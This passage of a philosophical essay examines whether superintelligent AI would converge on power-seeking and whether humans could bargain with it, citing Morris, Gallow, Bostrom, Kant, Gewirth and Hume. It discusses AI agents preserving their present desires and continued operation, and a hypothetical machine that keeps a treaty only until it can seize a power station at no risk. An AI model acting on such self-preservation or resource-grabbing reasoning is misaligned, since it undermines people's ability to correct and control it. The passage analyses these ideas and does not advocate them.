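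Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, is more hopeful. She argues that all intelligent systems need autonomy and continued operation, and that humans and AI could negotiate a lasting relationship based on these shared needs. She describes her proposal as theoretical and partly speculative. Shared needs can give two parties a reason to negotiate, but as the power station example shows, they don't guarantee that the weaker party will gain much from it.

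J. Dmitri Gallow questions how far agents with different aims converge on the same means. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he considers agents with randomly chosen desires and finds that rationality still favours leaving less to chance, preserving one's present desires, and keeping more choices open.

A simple case illustrates the last of these. Suppose turning left leads to one outcome, and turning right lets the agent choose between two others. If the agent's desires rank the three outcomes at random, its favourite will be on the right two times in three. But Gallow finds no similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that building a superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

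Defenders of convergence can reply that money, energy and computing power usually keep choices open. That seems right for many large-scale goals, though an agent that only wanted to finish a crossword would have little use for more of them. A real machine's desires also won't be chosen at random. Its training might make it more or less interested in resources than Gallow's average agent, so we can't predict from rationality alone how much conflict to expect.

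### Shared rules without shared concern

Even when agents keep to common rules, they may not care about one another. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers fairly because honesty is good for business. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he claimed that even a nation of devils could organise a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for his own protection but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. Under a good constitution, their selfish aims hold one another in check, so in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions.

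A treaty between the paperclip machine and the pi machine would be similar. Each would keep it for the sake of its own goal, though both might keep it perfectly for centuries and an observer judging by their behaviour alone might conclude that they had come to share some values. If the paperclip machine found a way to take the whole power station at no risk, it would have no reason left to keep the treaty, whereas an agent that cared about the pi machine would still have one.

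If Gewirth could prove his principle, it would protect the weak better than a treaty, because it requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it even requires them to help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, if they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves. A machine could follow such a rule without any affection for us, as a judge can protect the rights of a defendant she dislikes, and that might be enough to keep us safe. But Gewirth's proof fails at the step from one agent's needs to another's duties, and the arguments from self-interest work only between agents who have something to gain from each other.

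In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity, meaning kindness, would bind us to treat them gently, but we wouldn't owe them justice, and they could own only what we let them keep. Hume assumed that humans would be the stronger side.
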